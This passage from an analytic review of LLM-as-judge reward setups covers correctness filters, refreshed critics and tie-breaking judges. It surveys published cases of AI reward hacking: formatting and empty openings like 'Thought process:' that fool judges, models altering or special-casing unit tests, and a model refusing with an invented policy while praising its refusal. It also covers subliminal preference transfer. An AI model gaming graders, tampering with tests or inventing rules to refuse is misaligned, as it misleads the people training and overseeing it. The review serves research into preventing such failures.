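The judge's weights never changed, so changes in the judge can't explain the growth in plan length. The researchers strictly limited the plan's length in response, but left the reasoning before it unlimited. A length limit removes the easiest way to score well with the judge, but the model could still list many points briefly without developing any of them.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested a reward based on how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under a reference model. Responses averaged 2,371 characters when the reference was the previous round's model. When it was the original model, they averaged 2,255, about 5% less, and won more often in comparisons that adjusted for length. The researchers warn that a reference that changes between rounds can let the reward drift towards the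 model's own flawed preferences. The result is consistent with that warning, but one modest difference in length can't show that the preferences changed. Neither of these experiments used a correctness filter or measured whether the judge's preference for its own text grew from round to round.

A filter seems to have helped in training Llama 3. Meta found that training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own coding data did not help and could make it worse. The developers then checked each program automatically for errors and ran unit tests that the model had written. They kept only the dialogues that passed everything, about one million in all. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. However, after a failed test the model could change either the program or the test, so it could influence which solutions were kept.

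Meta also used the model's own scores for code explanations and documentation, where running a program reveals little about quality. For example, Llama 3 wrote documentation for existing code, then tried to recreate the code from the documentation alone. It compared the result with the original, and Meta trained on the examples with the highest scores. Because the model had the original code as a reference, its scores did not depend only on its own preferences. This comparison can catch documentation that leaves out what a function does, though it may still reward unnecessary detail.

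### Refreshing the critic on checkable tasks

Developers can reply that a self-judging model need not drift if they keep correcting the judge. The best-known attempt to do this is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, the model acts as a critic, comparing its own responses in pairs against written rubrics, and the rankings determine the reward. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with the model's latest outputs on tasks that have checkable answers. Practice on those tasks is meant to improve its judgments on the open-ended ones too.

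As the model changes, it may produce new kinds of convincing wrong answers that a frozen judge might miss. Training the critic on fresh examples can help it recognise them. In a filter-then-rank pipeline, such a critic could catch more false positives.

Every approved output has the same correctness label, so training a critic on those labels does not correct a preference for bold text or familiar phrasing among approved outputs. The critic might learn to read more carefully in general, and so get better at both judging correctness and choosing among approved outputs, but that needs to be tested separately.

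In July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on blind votes from users, with more than 3,000 votes. Another model, acting as judge, preferred its creative writing to a baseline's in 85.0% of comparisons. These results suggest that the whole training process produced a good model, but the published evidence doesn't include a comparison of a refreshed critic with a frozen one. Kimi K2 also isn't a test of tie-breaking, because its critic ranks open-ended responses that haven't been filtered for correctness.

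*SkillCoach* (2026) limits the judge in a different way. It lets rubrics for grading agents evolve, but takes the correctness result from the benchmark's output, which the judge cannot change. The system rejects a new rubric if the score on the fixed checks falls. The rubric must also improve both the quality score and the evidence behind it, such as how many key steps the judge can support with recorded events, and higher confidence from the judge is not enough. These rules make it harder for a rubric to succeed by making the judge more generous, though the judge still decides much of what counts as quality.

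Moonshot's rubrics forbid opening compliments and passages that explain why the response is good, to prevent reward hacking. They also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and reward clear, decisive answers. Moonshot warns that the model may therefore sound too certain when a question is ambiguous. Further training the critic on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct this in a tie-breaker, because a confident answer and a cautious one receive the same mark if both match the reference.

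## Recorded cases of reward hacking and what a correctness filter would have changed

Several research groups have published training runs in which a model learned to exploit its judge. In the best-documented runs, the judge had more power than a tie-breaker, because it either decided which answers were correct or supplied the whole reward. These runs are only indirect evidence of how a tie-breaker fails, but they show what the models learned to write, so we can work out which outputs a correctness filter would have rejected before the judge saw them.

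### Formatting that made wrong answers pass

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in a set of 16 training runs. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and its whole reward came from GPT-4o, which compared its answers with the known ones. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA, and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of questions the model had never trained on.

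By the end of training, the model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections called "Key context", but it hadn't learned more facts. In a check on 150 SimpleQA questions at that point, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the known answer. Of the answers that GPT-4o accepted, 85% did not contain it. GPT-4o graded the same answers five times and its totals varied by only about a point, so its bias was consistent. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, which doesn't fit its own table. The post also doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training curves.

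A filter that searched each answer for the known answer would have removed most of the reward for this trick. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the trained model's answers, but only 16.0% contained the known answer. Answers without it would have received no reward, however neatly the model formatted them. But text matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and a model could learn to list several possible answers to raise the chance that one matches.

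The filter would not have removed the judge's bias toward formatted answers. When Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to other models' answers, its acceptance rate rose by 7 to 13 points. GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while rewriting them, and Su doesn't report a check for this. A judge with this bias could still favor formatted answers among the correct ones, so using it as a tie-breaker might have trained the model toward the same style without the errors.

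Su later replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 11 of the 12 runs that used the original instructions didn't have the problem either. If one run in 12 goes wrong, 20 clean runs in a row will happen by chance about 18% of the time.

### When the judge is the filter

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter language model acted as the correctness filter, comparing each response with the reference answer and replying yes or no. The model in training soon stopped solving problems. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many consisted only of an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the filter accepted as correct.

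Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty responses on other judges. GPT-4o wrongly accepted a lone colon up to 35% of the time, and two large open models wrongly accepted "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking the majority verdict from several runs, did not reliably help.

A program that extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference would have prevented this failure completely, since an empty response such as "Solution" contains no answer. A tie-breaking judge might score "Solution" just as highly, but the program would have rejected it before the judge was used.

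Exact matching rejects some correct answers, so Zhao and colleagues instead trained a more robust language model as the filter. They cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge accepted almost none of the ten empty responses. But a model in training can find new ways to get wrong answers accepted, and the added examples cover only openings, not misleading phrases later in a solution. If the filter and the tie-breaker are similar language models, one phrase might also make both accept a wrong answer.

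### Tasks without a correct answer

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used general user requests, which have no known answer to check, to compare judges that reason in words before giving a score with judges that score immediately. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Each small judge then supplied the whole reward for training another model. Models trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with nearly full marks from that judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with a reasoning judge got high scores from both.

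The high marks from gpt-oss-120b were reward hacking too. When a user asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused, invented a policy that forbade such essays, announced the end of its response and praised the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave such responses high marks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

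The judges' accuracy in ordinary tests did not predict which judge a model would exploit in this way. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a non-reasoning judge with written criteria scored 89.7 and a reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet training against the non-reasoning judge produced a model whose scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed.

A simple check for refusals would have blocked the trick in the essay example, though the model might then have learned another. On a task with a proper filter, such as the booking function, a refusal would fail every unit test. The self-praise is harder to exclude, because unit tests don't check for the reassuring comments that sway code judges.

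In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The model earned reward for each rubric item that a judge marked as satisfied, and three stronger models checked the judge's marks. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of newly earned credit that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

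A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem, because the rubrics mostly rewarded what an answer included and left other things out. In the experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the model was trained with the stronger judge. The three checkers preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

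A fact-checking filter would have narrowed this damage by rejecting answers with false claims, as far as it could find them. It would have left the padding untouched, since a long and rambling answer can be accurate. As a tie-breaker, the same rubric would still favour whichever accurate answer covered the most items. (All the checkers were language models, and each training configuration ran only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

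Researchers could test these predictions by training models against a judge with a known bias, with and without a correctness filter, to measure how much reward hacking the filter prevents. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that gives a rubric judge such a bias and identifies when a model starts to exploit it.

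### Exploiting the filter

A filter can limit reward hacking only if the model can't exploit the filter too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three widely used programs that check mathematics answers with hand-written rules. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct. But on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, and the problem was worse with stronger models. For example, the rules can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Such a filter is hard to exploit, but it favours answers that look like the reference answer.

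To recover the lost answers, Huang and colleagues had a language model re-examine everything the rules rejected. Unlike a tie-breaker, the model could accept an output that had failed the check. With some language models in this role, training produced accuracy more than three points higher than with rules alone. But the model they had trained specially for this role was easier to exploit, even though it had been more accurate in ordinary tests than the models without that training. In further tests, empty characters or garbled text fooled most of the language models they tried. A tie-breaker would have prevented this kind of hacking, but it would not have recovered the correct answers that the rules reject.

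Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could calculate the true quality of every output. In the task, a model explains why a security policy allowed or blocked a request and names the features of the request that decided the outcome. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several flawed checks and compared the results with the true score, which was 0.731 before training.

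| Check used as the reward | Score on that check at the end of training | True score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Named features are enough to settle the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Named features include those that matter | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |

All four flawed checks gave full marks by the end, so the training score couldn't show which of them had done harm. Neither of the two checks on the named features penalised a model for naming too many. A filter of this kind would pass padded explanations, such as one that named eight features when three settled the decision. Unit tests can miss similar faults, as with the booking program that rearranged the user's list.

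The check on the decision alone is like a filter with no tie-breaker. Almost every output passed, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The language-model judge also examined the reasons, and it did no measurable harm. In a test of its rankings, it had preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time. A judge that passes such a test may therefore be a useful tie-breaker, though this was one run. The harm from the flawed checks varied. Compared with the exact calculation, the check for sufficient features lowered the true score by 0.218 in the main experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in repeat experiments with different software and models.

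### Persuasive errors

Filters for real software let errors through too. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted an incorrect patch. A tie-breaker makes this worse if it favors the incorrect patches over the correct ones, perhaps because the model explains them with more confidence.

Even a very small number of such errors may matter in training. Suppose that one approved output in 800 passes by tampering with the tests. In the worst case, a judge choosing from eight approved outputs would pick a tampering one whenever it was available, and 1% of the training examples would then contain tampering. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that could either solve a mathematics puzzle or manipulate the test that checked it. The models learned to manipulate the test when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning data contained such manipulation.

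*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, is often cited as evidence that ordinary training can make errors more persuasive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically trains a model using scores from a reward model that imitates human preferences. The paper tested models that answered questions about long stories and models that wrote programs, and reported that training made both better at convincing human evaluators without making them correct more often.

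A later re-analysis attributes much of the story result to bugs in the code. The software cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the model usually couldn't know the answer and often could do no better than a convincing guess. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The re-analysis gave both models enough of the story and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. Withholding the text again lowered accuracy considerably, but training still didn't reduce it, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

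The original authors reply that many training systems shorten long inputs. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human judges who have no time to read it. Their critics object that the paper doesn't mention either choice. The critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They doubt that similar cuts explain most of the programming result, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

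In the story task, checking the model's choice against the known answer would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it, because each question had two options and a blind guess would pass half the time. The approved outputs would include lucky guesses with invented quotations, and a tie-breaker that hadn't read the story would tend to choose the most convincing of them. In the programming task, the reward was already a weak correctness filter because it depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

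### Habits that spread through acceptable answers

Two lines of research from 2025 suggest that a model can learn bad habits from good answers, although neither began with a tie-breaker. If so, the third claim in the case for safety, that a tie-breaker cannot teach a model to please the judge, is harder to defend.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the incorrect one, which they counted as a hack. The model did this 28% of the time when the instructions encouraged it. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used an AI judge and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the encouragement from the prompts and trained the model on these examples.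 On new problems of the same kind, it hacked more often than before. When they left the encouragement in the training prompts, it hacked less often.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the examples included reasoning about the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. Training on these examples without the original instructions taught the model to think about passing tests even when it wasn't asked to. The same data also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which already hacked often, hacked less after training, but they improved less than when the training prompts kept the encouragement.

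In this experiment the change of prompt introduced the habit, and no judge ranked the honest solutions. But a tie-breaker that favoured reasoning about tests could select for the same habit, and a filter that checked only the code would not stop it. An ordinary filter would have done even worse here by rejecting every honest solution, since they all fail the incorrect test. The experiment used one kind of task and a small dataset, and it had no comparison run trained on the code alone. Azarbal and colleagues don't think the effect explains reward hacking in leading models today. Azarbal later reversed the method to reduce misbehaviour, generating answers under instructions that discourage it and training on them under instructions that allow it.

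*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud and colleagues (2025), reports that a model passed on a preference through data with no readable trace of it. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed any output that contained anything but number lists. A "student" copy of the same model trained on the remaining lists and then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

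The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one set of runs, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

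*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a biased model that, like a tie-breaker, could only choose among a student's outputs, rather than write the training data as a teacher would. A neutral student wrote five lists of numbers per prompt, and the researchers discarded those that broke the rules. A judge told to love a particular animal then picked the best and worst of the remaining lists, and the student trained on those choices. For cats and lions, this training moved the student towards the judge's favourite animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. The result for pandas was weak. The method exaggerates the bias of a normal judge, because it ranked each list by how much more probable the list became when the judge was told to love the animal.

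Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing a tie-breaker. They used GRPO to train two small models to write lists of numbers or invented words. A list that broke the rules got the lowest reward in its group, and a judge's score ordered the valid lists. For each comparison, they trained two copies of the same model, each with a judge that favoured a different animal. In 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge type, kind of list and pair of animals, the copies' preferences moved apart in the expected direction by more than chance would explain. In two combinations, they replaced the judge's scores with ranks and found no detectable difference, so the order alone was enough to transfer the preference. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

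Most of these shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and few of the students gave noticeably different answers. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers also influenced one of the two models, but changed its implied choices by at most about one percentage point. The judge's score was the probability it assigned to the list, whereas a real tie-breaker would normally judge quality. The valid lists were also all equally good, so every choice between them was a true tie.

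Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Self-critique pipelines are therefore the most exposed to this hidden influence, and a judge from another developer may reduce it. A different judge would not stop a model from learning a visible preference, such as one for short answers. The brevity rules taught that preference without any judge.
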